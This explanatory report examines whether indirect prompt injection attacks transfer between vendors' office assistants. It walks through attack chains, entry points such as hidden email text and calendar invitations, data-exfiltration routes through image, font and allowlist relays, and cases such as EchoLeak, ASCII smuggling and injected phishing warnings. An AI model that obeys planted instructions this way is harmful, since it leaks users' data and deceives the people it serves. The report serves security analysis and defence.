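# Transfer of Prompt Injection Attacks Between Vendors' Office AI Assistants

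## Office assistants, prompt injection and the meaning of transfer

An office assistant is an AI feature that reads and acts on a user's mail, calendar, chats and documents. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace, the suite that contains Gmail, Docs and Drive. Both use large language models, which generate text in response to the text they receive. Much of that text comes from people other than the user, since anyone can send an email and many people share files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that the assistant treats them as the user's. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA).

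Researchers usually demonstrate a prompt injection attack on one vendor's assistant. The attack transfers if it also works on another vendor's. Transfer matters to anyone deciding whether a published attack on Copilot is a reason to worry about Gemini, or the reverse. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no, because an attack on an office assistant has several parts, and some may work on the second assistant while others fail.

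### What an assistant does with one request

Suppose a user asks Copilot which of this morning's messages need her attention. The model has no access to her inbox, so the product has to supply the messages. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, before the model runs, Copilot searches the organisation's data through Microsoft Graph, the interface to everything stored in Microsoft 365, and adds what it finds to the user's prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding. According to its support pages, the added material can include emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and anything the user attaches.

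The model then receives a single text, called its context. According to Zenity Labs, a group that researches the security of AI agents, this text combines the user's original prompt, the retrieved material and system instructions, which are standing directions that the user does not see. Copilot can also return to the data sources several times during one request.

The product also processes the model's output before showing it to the user. Microsoft's training material says this stage includes further lookups, safety and compliance checks, and "command generation", which produces commands for an app to carry out. Tools are used at this stage. A tool is a function that the product lets the model call, such as one that sends a message or creates a calendar entry. Tools have become a large part of what vendors sell. Li (2026), in *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace*, reports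 that Gemini can now complete tasks that span several Workspace apps from whichever app the user has open.

A stranger's email can pass for an instruction because the model receives it in the same text as the user's question. Vendors can put markers around the retrieved material and train models to give it less authority, but the markers are part of the same text, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form field meant for a name or an address. Programmers could fix that by sending the database its commands and its data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, because language models do not distinguish data from instructions.

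Access permissions do not prevent prompt injection. Microsoft stresses that Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can open, but that includes emails in the user's inbox, whoever wrote them. If the model treats an email's text as an instruction, it acts with the user's access to the company's files, which the sender does not have.

### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaking

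The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when it mostly meant hostile text that users typed into a chatbot themselves. These direct injections are usually meant to make an application ignore or reveal its developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never use the assistant.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although press reports often confuse the two. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its developer has trained it to refuse. An injection can involve only routine actions, such as forwarding a file or adding a meeting, which are wrong only because an attacker requested them. A model that is very hard to jailbreak may therefore still be easy to attack through prompt injection.

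Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Office assistants were not yet widely available, so they built a stand-in, a chat application with mock tools for searching, reading the page a user has open, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. They ran it on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. In one demonstration, a message containing hostile text made the mock email client send that text to the people in the user's address book.

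They also attacked a real product, Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they opened pages stored on their own computer in Microsoft's Edge browser, whose sidebar let Bing Chat read the current page. Text hidden from human readers was enough to steer the conversation. In various tests, Bing Chat tried to get users to reveal their names, misreported search results and avoided a particular newspaper as a source. Injection could also deliver a jailbreak. Bing Chat's filter ended the session when a user typed one, but the same sort of text worked when it arrived through a web page.

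The underlying fault, according to Greshake and colleagues, is that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled". They supported this with demonstrations. They did not measure success rates, which they thought too complex to do properly for open-ended conversations, but they remark that their prompts often worked at the first attempt. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, their injections were possible but fragile, and worked much less well inside larger programs. The paper therefore established that this kind of attack exists, but left open how widely a given attack works.

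### The attack chain

An injection may achieve nothing even if the model obeys it. To do harm, it must succeed at every stage of the attack chain: entry, obedience, action and outcome.

In a harmless invented example, Ingrid manages the office of a small firm and gets a weekly menu by email from a caterer. One week, in a line below the menu, the caterer asks AI assistants to create a calendar entry for Thursday's soup. Ingrid does not open the email. She asks her AI assistant which of the morning's messages need her attention.

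Entry succeeds when the assistant's search retrieves the emailed menu, which puts the caterer's line in the model's context. The email is the entry point, where hostile text reaches the assistant. Obedience succeeds if the model treats the line as an instruction to follow. Action succeeds if the model calls the calendar tool and the product carries out the call. The outcome the caterer wanted is the word "soup" on Ingrid's calendar for Thursday.

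Each stage can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The search might skip the menu as advertising. The model might mention in its summary that the caterer's email contains an odd request to AI assistants, but not act on it. The model might follow the request, but the product might ask Ingrid to confirm the action, and she might decline. Or the entry might go into a secondary calendar that she never checks, so the caterer doesn't sell any soup. Someone who saw only the final result would record the same failure in all four cases, though the causes have little in common and each needs a different fix.

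Some attacks use no tool. If the planted text makes the assistant put a false sentence in its summary, the action is displaying that sentence, and the outcome is that the user believes it. In data theft, the outcome depends on an exit channel, the route by which private data reaches the attacker.

Ingrid's case would count as zero-click, security researchers' term for an attack that needs no deliberate action by the victim on the hostile content. She typed a question, but she never opened the menu or clicked on anything in it. The term doesn't indicate how often the attack works.

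Comparing assistants requires two more terms. The payload is the exact text an attacker plants, which here is the caterer's line. The attack pattern is the general method, which can be used with any number of differently worded payloads. In this case, the attacker puts a request to the assistant in routine commercial mail to make it write to the calendar.

### Vendor, model and product

Reports of attacks tend to name a brand, such as "Copilot", which combines three things that can vary separately: a vendor, a model and a product. The vendor is the company that sells the assistant and is responsible for it. The model is the trained system that turns the context into an output. The product, which is what people use, consists of the model and a product layer. The product layer is everything the vendor builds around the model, including retrieval, tools, permissions, filters and display. An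 allowlist, a list of the only sites or actions a product permits, is part of this layer and can stay in place when the vendor changes the model.

Copilot's models change often. Microsoft added Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, to parts of Copilot in September 2025, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. In May 2026 Microsoft made Claude the default in Copilot for Excel and PowerPoint. Two months later it named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork, Copilot's workspace for long tasks with many steps. Microsoft's public roadmap lists ten announcements of new models in Copilot between 27 April and 11 November 2026. Four are about OpenAI's models, five are about Anthropic's, and one, on 22 September, is about both. The list is incomplete, since Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5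 in Copilot* (2026) describes two more models that users could select by early October. The latest model on the roadmap is Claude Fable 5.2, which Microsoft began to roll out in Cowork and in Copilot Studio, its kit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026). Microsoft also has its own models, which handled a small fraction of requests in Excel and Outlook in July, according to figures in The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*.

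Two Copilot customers may also have different models on the same day. European organisations are the clearest case. Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced on 5 November that these organisations would get Claude under Microsoft's arrangement for keeping European customers' data in the region. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft switches those models on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled them.

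A Copilot user may not know which model produced an answer. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (rquickenden, 2026) describes how either the user or Copilot can choose the model. A single answer can also involve more than one model, since Copilot's Researcher feature can draft a report with one and have another improve it, according to Microsoft's page on its outside AI suppliers. A write-up that says only "we tested Copilot in September 2026" therefore doesn't identify which model or models were tested.

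Google's case looks simpler because Google both develops the Gemini models and sells the assistant, but the name "Gemini" is ambiguous. It can mean a family of models, a stand-alone chatbot or the assistant inside Workspace, and an attack that works on the chatbot may not work in Gmail. The Workspace assistant also keeps gaining features. Hale (2026) reports in *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs* that users can now talk to it in Docs, Drive and Gmail through "Live" tools built into the apps. Outsiders cannot easily tell which version of Gemini answers a given request in Workspace.

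A test across vendors can therefore involve only one model, while a test within one vendor's products can compare several. Both are possible in Excel, where Copilot can run on Claude and Anthropic has offered its own Claude assistant since May 2026, as it has in PowerPoint and Word, according to Business Today's *Microsoft data shows Claude struggling to catch up with Copilot in Office*. IDM reports that Microsoft's Cowork, at launch, ran Claude in the same harness (the software that runs a model step by step and gives it tools) as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The two products therefore shared part of the product layer as well as a model family.

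| Assistants compared | Vendor | Model | Product layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel on GPT-6 Sol, and on Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | Different | Largely the same |
| Copilot in Excel on Claude, and Anthropic's own assistant in Excel | Different | Possibly the same | Different |
| Copilot Cowork at launch, and Claude Cowork | Different | Same family | Partly shared |
| Copilot in Outlook, and Gemini in Gmail | Different | Different | Different |

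Most people who ask about transfer between vendors are thinking of the comparison between Outlook and Gmail. It is also the hardest comparison to interpret, because every part of the system changes at once. If an attack works on Copilot but fails on Gemini, the cause may be the model, a filter or a missing tool.

### Direct and adapted transfer

Transfer is either direct or adapted. In direct transfer, a payload that worked on one assistant also works unchanged on another. In adapted transfer, the same attack pattern works on another assistant after someone changes the payload or a stage of the chain.

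The caterer has another customer, Tomas, whose firm uses a different vendor's assistant. Tomas gets the same email as Ingrid and asks his assistant much the same question. If soup turns up in his calendar, the payload has transferred directly. If it doesn't, and the caterer rewords the line until it does, that is adapted transfer with a new payload. If Tomas's assistant ignores commercial mail but reads invitations, and the caterer moves the line into an invitation, that is adapted transfer with a new entry point. The result is less clear if the assistant tells Tomas that it tried to add the soup but has no access to his calendar. A researcher who studies models might well count that as a success because the model obeyed the injected instruction, while the person in charge of security at Tomas's firm would count it as a failure because the calendar didn't change.

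A headline could describe any of these as "the same attack works on both". That description is ambiguous unless the writer names the payload, the pattern and the stages that succeeded against each assistant.

Direct transfer is the more striking result because an attacker could send everybody the same message without knowing which assistant they use. But its absence is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker may need only an afternoon to reword a payload that failed because of its phrasing. Adapted transfer is the more relevant test for a defender who expects a determined attacker.

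Transfer of a pattern is also much easier to claim, because the claim depends on how broadly the pattern is described. "Put a calendar request in commercial mail" is narrow enough for a test to refute. "Plant instructions where the assistant will read them" covers every indirect prompt injection, so under that description any two assistants with any such weakness share an attack. There is no natural boundary between adapting an attack and inventing a new one, but a tester can fix the description of the pattern before trying the second assistant and afterwards list every change the attack needed.

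In early work, Greshake and colleagues tested an injection designed to get users to reveal their names on both Bing Chat and a mock application they had built. The paper does not report how many attempts they made on either one. The test is good evidence that the weakness was not limited to one badly built product. But because every application in the paper ran on an OpenAI model, it gives no evidence about whether an attack would transfer to an assistant that uses another company's model.

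A claim of transfer that others could check would be that the caterer's line, sent unchanged by email, created a calendar entry both in Copilot running Claude Opus 5.5 and in Gemini in Gmail in the first week of December 2026. The claim would also need numbers, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. The usual ones are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, and the transfer rate, which is the share of payloads successful on one assistant that also succeed on another. The transfer rate in one direction does not give the rate in the other, because most of the payloads that work on Copilot might work on Gemini while few of those that work on Gemini work on Copilot.

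## How hostile text reaches an assistant

Hostile text can reach an office assistant through an email, a calendar invitation, a shared file or, if the recipient's firm accepts them, a chat message from outside. Microsoft's and Google's suites both have all of these entry points, so an attacker who moves from one suite to the other can often use the same one, although the rest of the attack may not work.

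### Email, invitations, documents and chat

Most emails use HTML, which lets the sender hide part of the text from the recipient. The assistant may still receive that text. Some attacks require the user to open the message and press a summary button. Others require only a general question about the inbox, because the assistant then fetches recent messages itself.

An invitation can put a stranger's text in a user's calendar before the user accepts it. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a test for the security company FireTail in which Gemini read an event that the recipient had not accepted and gave details that differed from those on the user's screen. Gemini reads such an event when the user asks about the week's meetings. Whether the event appears in the calendar depends partly on a setting, since Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, from known senders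 only, or only after the user responds to the email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assume that most people never change the default, and add that the stricter settings wouldn't stop a colleague or a spouse. The security firm Miggo's attack on Gemini, covered under data theft in the next section, also arrives through a calendar invitation.

An attacker needs only a user's email address to share a document with them. Google warns on its prompt injection help page that a user may unintentionally refer to hostile shared content in a prompt. The assistant's search may also retrieve the file without the user mentioning it, because it seems relevant to a question. Attackers can place instructions in parts of a long document that nobody reads, or hide them with formatting. An attack can also spread from one document to another, as a later section describes for Word.

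There is less evidence of attacks through chat messages. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reports that Zenity, the company behind Zenity Labs, hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 through Teams messages, as well as through emails and invitations. In a chat, the text that the user doesn't see may be a message she hasn't read yet, which the assistant would read when she asks it to catch her up on the conversation. Chat is in principle an entry point to both Copilot and Gemini, but none of the Gemini attacks in this section came through Google Chat.

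### A false security warning in two vendors' summaries

The closest match between vendors comes from two reports published eight months apart. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw in Gemini for Workspace that an unnamed researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. In March 2026, the security company Permiso showed in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* that an email could make Copilot do much the same thing.

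In both cases, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that also contains text for the assistant. In the Gemini example, formatting made this text invisible. Permiso put its text at the end of an email and noted that formatting could hide it there too. Neither attack is zero-click, because nothing happens until the recipient asks the assistant to summarize that email.

The recipient then gets a summary with a false warning. In Gemini, the summary included a warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and a phone number to call, while Copilot's included a warning of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and a link. The attacker still needs the user to call the number or click the link.

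Permiso thinks many readers would act on such a warning. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the Copilot flaw, as saying that people's distrust of suspicious emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". This is plausible, since the warning appears in the assistant's own panel and formatting, but neither report tested how many office workers would pick up the phone after seeing it.

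In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link, so that a click could have sent it to the attacker. Figueroa describes no similar test on Gemini, so the evidence doesn't show whether the two products differ in this respect. Figueroa also wrote that the technique applies to Gemini in Docs, Slides and Drive search, but didn't describe a test of it there.

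Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of attackers using the method, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that Google planned to build further defences into Gemini later that year. Google had already published mitigations after similar attacks in 2024, but Figueroa wrote that the method remained viable.

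Microsoft treated the problem Permiso reported on 23 January 2026 as a specific flaw it could fix. It reproduced the flaw within five days and finished distributing its fixes on 11 March, 47 days after the report. The flaw also received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-26133*, rates it "Important" and credits Ahmeti. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) scores its severity at 7.1 out of 10, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists no known exploitation. Figueroa gives no dates for Google's handling of the Gemini report, so the two companies' speed can't be compared.

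In both reports, text in an email makes the assistant add a false security warning to its summary. This narrow attack pattern worked on both vendors' assistants, which is good evidence that it can be adapted. Permiso cites 0DIN's report as related work but doesn't report trying 0DIN's payload on Copilot, and neither report includes a test of the other vendor's product. The two reports therefore provide no evidence of direct transfer. They also leave open whether both assistants were vulnerable on the same day, since Google was changing its defences in the months between the reports.

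### Differences among Copilot's own surfaces

Permiso asked for email summaries with the "Summarize" button in Outlook, in the Copilot chat pane beside an Outlook message, and in Copilot in Teams. The hostile text came from an email each time, including in the Teams test, so these tests don't add to the evidence on chat messages as an entry point.

Outlook's button flagged the simplest test as suspicious and did not summarise the email. With other emails, it sometimes produced a normal summary and ignored the planted instruction, and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it sometimes followed the planted instruction, depending on the email program. Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary and then add the attacker's text.

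An attack can fail to transfer even between two parts of Copilot. Permiso concluded that the surfaces "behave like different products", with different safeguards and ways of failing. It didn't establish whether the models, the system instructions or the filters caused these differences. Permiso also gives no attack success rates. Its ranking of the surfaces is a useful description of what the testers encountered, but a few more attempts on each might have changed it.

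The finding makes comparisons between vendors harder to interpret. If a researcher tried Permiso's email on Gemini in Gmail and the attack failed, the result would look like a difference between vendors when compared with Copilot in Teams. But there would be no difference from Copilot's Outlook button when the attack also fails there. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify the surface as well as the vendor.

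As Permiso points out, a user who gets a refusal from Copilot in Outlook may well ask again in Teams, because she sees both as the same assistant. Her safety may then depend on the app with the weakest protections.

### Fourteen scenarios on Google's assistants

Nassi and colleagues studied how much damage one successful injection could do. They used their own accounts to test Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They assumed the victim was a private individual with a Gmail account and perhaps some smart-home devices, so much of the work concerns Google's consumer assistants. Those assistants read the same kinds of mail, calendar events and files as the assistant inside Workspace.

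Most of the attacks put the hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation, and some put it in the subject line of an email. The paper also names shared documents as an entry point. Its summary table lists a Google document for the first few scenarios, but the text describes invitations for the same scenarios. The user only had to ask the assistant about upcoming events or recent emails. The paper calls this "1/2-click" because the victim has to do something, but it is something people do several times a day.

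Google's assistant consists of a central model, the orchestrator, and specialised agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context private. This separation should have limited the damage, but the Calendar agent has to report what it found to the orchestrator, and its report included the hostile event title. Once in the orchestrator's context, the title could lead to an action in somebody's house.

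The authors divide their 14 scenarios into five threat classes:

| Threat class | What the attack reaches | Scenarios and the authors' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive speech (high), unwanted advertising (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
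| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), finding the user's location (high), streaming the user's video through Zoom (critical), stealing event titles (very high), stealing email subjects (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

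The paper claims to demonstrate all 14 attack scenarios, but it directly demonstrates only 11. It infers the phishing scenario from the advertising attack, which had already placed a link in front of the user. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It infers the worm, an attack that spreads by emailing itself to the victim's contacts, from the theft of email data, and the researchers didn't build one.

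The risk ratings use a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and higher scores mean an easier attack. A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating from very low to critical.

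In nearly every scenario, the attacker is assumed to need a laptop (scored 3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). These scores average 2.5, above the 2.4 needed for a rating of "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for user interaction because the victim must also hand over some details, which lowers its average to about 2.17, or "likely".

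They conclude that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk. The ratings they list give 10 out of 14, or 71%, which is a minor difference. A larger problem is that none of the six factors is the attack success rate. "Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to attempt. They filmed their attacks, so there is good reason to think the attacks worked, but an attack that works once in 50 attempts would get the same likelihood score as one that works every time.

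The rating after defences is more fragile. The authors estimate that, against five combined defences, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level expertise in AI and months of preparation. The average likelihood then falls to about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2, and six scenarios drop to medium risk. If the attacker's task were one point easier on a single factor, the average would be 1.33 and all six would return to high. The estimate is also a judgement, which the authors didn't test by attacking an assistant with those defences.

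The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked them to wait 90 days before publishing. It then extended user confirmation to more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to filter out hostile instructions. Google reran the researchers' prompts and many variations, and reported that the fixes worked. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

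Another vendor's assistant also reads invitations, but it can open a window only if it has a tool for controlling one. The same limit applies to a lesser extent within Google's own products, where the attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android because they relied on its permissions. On an iPhone, the assistant could read the same invitation and follow its instructions but still fail to complete the action.

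### Zenity's demonstrations at Black Hat

Zenity has made the most direct claim of transfer. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, it demonstrated attacks on six enterprise products, most of which are not office assistants in the usual sense. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a write-up by one of the speakers, lists them and distinguishes zero-click attacks from "1click" attacks, in which the user must also do something unwise, such as following a link.

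| Product | Entry point | What Zenity showed | Type | Status when Zenity published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | Shared file | Theft of access keys from Drive; false memories that led to bad advice | Zero-click | Fixed |
| Copilot Studio agent for customer service | Contact from the internet | Theft of customer records | Zero-click | Fixed |
| Cursor, a coding assistant, connected to Jira, a ticket system | Support ticket | Theft of a developer's credentials | Zero-click | Ticket closed |
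| Salesforce Einstein, a sales assistant | Web enquiry form | Changes to customers' email addresses | Zero-click | Ticket closed |
| Gemini | Email or invitation | A phishing link; false bank details for a supplier | 1click | Ticket closed |
| Microsoft Copilot | Email | A phishing link | 1click | Ticket closed |

Zenity's "zero-click" label for the ChatGPT attack is questionable. SecurityWeek reports that the victim tells ChatGPT to process the hostile file, although it also says the attack needs no interaction. If the victim has to choose that file, the attack isn't zero-click in the sense used here.

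Only the last two rows are a matched pair. The speaker writes that the attacks Zenity had shown on Copilot in 2024 "work today on Gemini" and still worked on Copilot. In both cases, an attacker sends an email designed to take effect when the user makes a common request, such as asking for a summary of their emails. The assistant then offers the user a phishing link. This is at least adapted transfer. It may be direct transfer if Zenity sent both assistants the same text, but the speaker doesn't say whether it did, and reports no attack success rates.

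The other demonstrations are better evidence that many products share a general weakness than that one attack works everywhere, though some cite them as proof of the latter. Zenity had to find a different entry point and harmful action for each product. One attack used a support ticket to steal a developer's credentials and another used a web form to redirect a company's mail, and they had little in common beyond planted instructions.

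Some of Zenity's claims are also inferences from what it showed. It found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet and hundreds of mailboxes that automatically open Jira tickets. These are possible targets, and Zenity doesn't claim to have attacked them all. It says "every Gemini user" was vulnerable, based on two listed demonstrations. Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, a summary for a wider audience, adds that Teams messages and shared documents could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal past chats, but the only Copilot demonstration in the speaker's list is the phishing link. That attack is supposed to come through the calendar, according to the text, but the demonstration uses email.

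Zenity told SecurityWeek that the vendors had marked the unpatched issues "won't fix". Google and Salesforce disagreed. Google said it had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue", and Salesforce said it had fixed its flaw on 11 July, before the conference. Zenity's *AI Agent Security Black Hat Recap*, from a year later, covers browsers with built-in AI agents and doesn't repeat the comparison of Gemini with Copilot.

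### Invisible characters and partial transfer

FireTail came closer to running the same test on several vendors' assistants. In 2025 it tested six assistants with "ASCII smuggling", which hides instructions in characters that a model can read but a person's screen doesn't show. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, three resisted it and three didn't. FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) tests a related technique, which hides text behind an emoji.

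| Assistant | Invisible characters, 2025 | Text behind an emoji, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Resisted |
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Microsoft Copilot | Resisted | Not listed |
| Meta's assistant | Not listed | Resisted |

This looks like partial transfer, because the technique worked on some vendors' assistants and failed on others. DeepSeek's results also show that two closely related techniques can transfer differently. But the cross-vendor comparison mainly covered chatbots. The example in Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* is a prompt in a chat box, which skips the entry stage. FireTail's calendar demonstration, in which hidden text replaced the organiser's name and the meeting link, was only on Gemini. The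 press reports don't specify which of Microsoft's Copilots resisted.

The other three assistants probably resist the attack because their vendors have patched them. Infopackets reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked it by cleaning the text they receive. Language Log's post on invisible text quotes the researcher Joseph Thacker, who had been amazed to find that earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models could read invisible characters. The post also cites an August 2024 report that Microsoft had fixed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. FireTail's test might therefore have produced different results two years earlier.

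FireTail reported the flaw to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering". Google also argued that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. The false password warning in 0DIN's report was social engineering too, and two months earlier Google had told the press that it was strengthening its defences against that kind of attack. FireTail's chief executive suggested that organisations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Calendar until Google fixed the flaw. The coverage reports no response from the companies behind Grok and DeepSeek.

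### An attack through the browser

Gispan, a researcher at the browser-security company LayerX, found that a browser extension could put text into an assistant's prompt box and read the reply. Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many can read and change the pages a user visits. Because the prompt box is part of such a page, the same attack reaches many vendors' assistants and depends little on how each one works. Gispan lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek as vulnerable, and describes working demonstrations for ChatGPT and for Gemini in Workspace.

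In the Workspace demonstration, the extension sent prompts through Gemini's side panel, even after the user had closed it, and extracted confidential files. The extension needed no special permissions. LayerX reported the problem to Google.

This attack puts hostile text in the place reserved for the user's own requests, so it isn't an indirect prompt injection. Everything available to the model indicates that the user has asked a question. (Links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which a later section covers, use the same place.) The attack therefore transfers easily among assistants that people use in a browser, but its success on two of them isn't evidence that both are vulnerable to hostile emails.

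The attacker must first get a malicious extension into the victim's browser or take over one that is already there. LayerX considers this a modest obstacle and reports that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. Most of those extensions are presumably harmless. If a company does have a malicious one, switching from Copilot to Gemini would not help, and a filter on incoming mail and documents would miss the attack because the hostile text does not arrive that way.

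## How an obeyed instruction leads to data theft or false output

After a model obeys a planted instruction, an attacker who wants private data needs the assistant to find it and put it somewhere an outsider can read it, while one who only wants to mislead the user needs the assistant to display a false answer. Data theft depends on more of the product layer, so it can fail in more ways on another vendor's assistant.

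### The lethal trifecta

Data theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, even if the model obeys everything it reads. A particular attack may still fail when all three are present.

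An office assistant meets two of the conditions by design. Ingrid wants hers to read her mail, and her mail contains text from strangers. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger's write-up of a conference talk, makes the same point about Microsoft 365 Copilot. He argues that vendors can realistically restrict only outside communication, because nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

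It is harder to tell from a list of features whether an assistant meets the third condition. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot could not send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak, the best-known attack on it, but it still leaked data. An office suite is built for sharing, and many of its functions involve contact with an outside server or another person's account.

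Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit channel. The list is good evidence that the general pattern recurs across vendors, but not that any one payload does, because the cases have little in common beyond the trifecta itself.

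### How private data gets out

Suppose Ingrid's caterer wants to know what a rival has quoted her, and the quote is in her inbox. The caterer uses a planted line to tell the assistant to include a picture from the caterer's website in its answer, with the rival's price in the picture's address. When the answer appears, Ingrid's browser requests the picture from the website. That request contains the price, so the caterer can read it in the website's log even if the picture doesn't exist.

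A link can carry data in the same way, but Ingrid has to click it. Researchers prefer images because browsers load them automatically. Rehberger reported an image leak of this kind in Bing Chat in 2023. He writes that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix such a leak and that many others followed (a later section compares their fixes).

In late 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot could preview web pages inside a chat. The preview removed ordinary images but still loaded other outside files, including fonts, and a font request can carry data just as an image request can. In one demonstration, a user working with a malicious shared Word document typed a greeting to Copilot, which then looked up one of the user's emails and leaked its contents. Rehberger showed the leak in Word on the desktop, Word on the web and Excel. He reported it in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March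 2026.

Vendors also limit which sites a page may contact by publishing a content security policy, an allowlist that the user's browser enforces. If the caterer's site isn't on Copilot's list, Ingrid's browser won't request the picture. But a large vendor's list tends to include the vendor's own services, and some of those fetch web addresses on request, for example to preview a link. An attacker can use such a service as a relay. The browser contacts the permitted service, which then contacts the attacker's site, so the data gets out even though the browser enforced the allowlist.

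The available relays depend heavily on the product, because each vendor permits different sites, and they can even depend on the app. Rehberger found that Copilot's allowlist varied with the site that hosted it and was often too broad. He concluded that it wasn't a reliable security boundary.

An assistant that can write to the suite may be able to leak data without using an outside website. Ingrid's assistant could create a calendar event called "Lunch", put the rival's price in the description and invite the caterer. To anyone looking at network traffic, this would look like a person arranging lunch. Some suite features can also leak data through image loading. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork that let data leak through a message from the agent to the user's own inbox, because opening the message could load outside images.

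### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account, and it describes an attack that had to overcome some protection at every stage.

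The attack could begin only if Copilot retrieved the email for a user's question. An email about one subject will match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered several workplace subjects. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so their explanation of why the long email helped rests on an assumption about the search.

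Microsoft used classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to catch injections before they reached Copilot's main model. The classifiers missed this email because it read like instructions to the employee who received it. Ravia argues that such text is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. That seems right, since much office email consists of instructions.

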